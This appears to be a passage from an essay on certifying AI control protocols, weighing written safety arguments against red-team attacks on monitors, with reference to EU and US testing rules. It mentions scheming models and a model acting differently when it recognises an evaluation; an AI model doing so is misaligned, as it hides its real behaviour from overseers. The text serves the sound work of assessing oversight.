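The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, carry out and document adversarial testing, and assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out these duties in more detail. Companies that sign it send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, including test results and a justification for accepting the remaining risks. They must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Because the code covers loss of control, signatories need both a written argument and testing for that risk. However, the Act refers to adversarial testing of the model, and a certifier of a control protocol also needs someone to attack the monitors and staff around the model.

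A June 2026 US executive order calls on companies to let the government see powerful models before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the resulting voluntary framework tests how well models can hack. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures or the starting date. In October the framework was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was unclear which models the framework covered.

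A hacking test shows how dangerous a model could be as an adversary, but not whether a particular protocol would contain it. A certifier could use the result to decide how skilled her red team has to be.

Developers' frameworks also call for written arguments and tests, but the two don't always support the same claim. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes that Google DeepMind's framework assesses misuse, automated AI research and misalignment as separate risks and doesn't cover combinations, such as a person misusing a model that is also scheming. If reviewers study misalignment while the red team tests for misuse, the certifier has only one kind of evidence about each risk.

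### Leaning on argument or on attack

The best reason to rely mainly on argument is that the worst failures may be too rare to appear in any practical test. But an argument can't establish a very low probability of failure either, unless its assumptions are almost certainly true. If there is a one percent chance that an assumption is false and the scheme fails as a result, reasoning from that assumption can't show that the chance of failure is one in a million.

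A few days of expert reading certainly cost less than a red-team exercise, but a thorough argument that a critical system is safe can be very expensive. Bloomfield and Littlewood report that safety assurance for about 20,000 lines of software on a Paris railway took 100 person-years.

Attacking a live system is risky. A red team could interrupt a real service or release data it was only supposed to pretend to steal, and Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity tests reached the real internet. The team can instead attack an isolated copy and use harmless files, but someone then has to check that the copy matches the live system. This check also involves running the system, but it is fairly safe.

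When a red team records a breach, the certifier has good reason to believe the result, because an attack shows what the system does, while design documents describe what its builders meant it to do. When the red team fails, however many attacks it tried, she still has to argue that the team was strong enough, that the model didn't behave differently because it recognised the exercise, and that the rules of the exercise didn't exclude the most dangerous route.

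It therefore makes more sense to choose the balance between design review and red-teaming separately for each claim. A certifier can verify a firewall by reviewing the design and quickly checking each server, but somebody has to attack a monitor to measure its detection rate. If safety depends on an event being too rare to test for, and the argument for its rarity rests on an assumption nobody can check, the certifier should ask for a different design. For example, the developer could remove the permission that makes the event dangerous.
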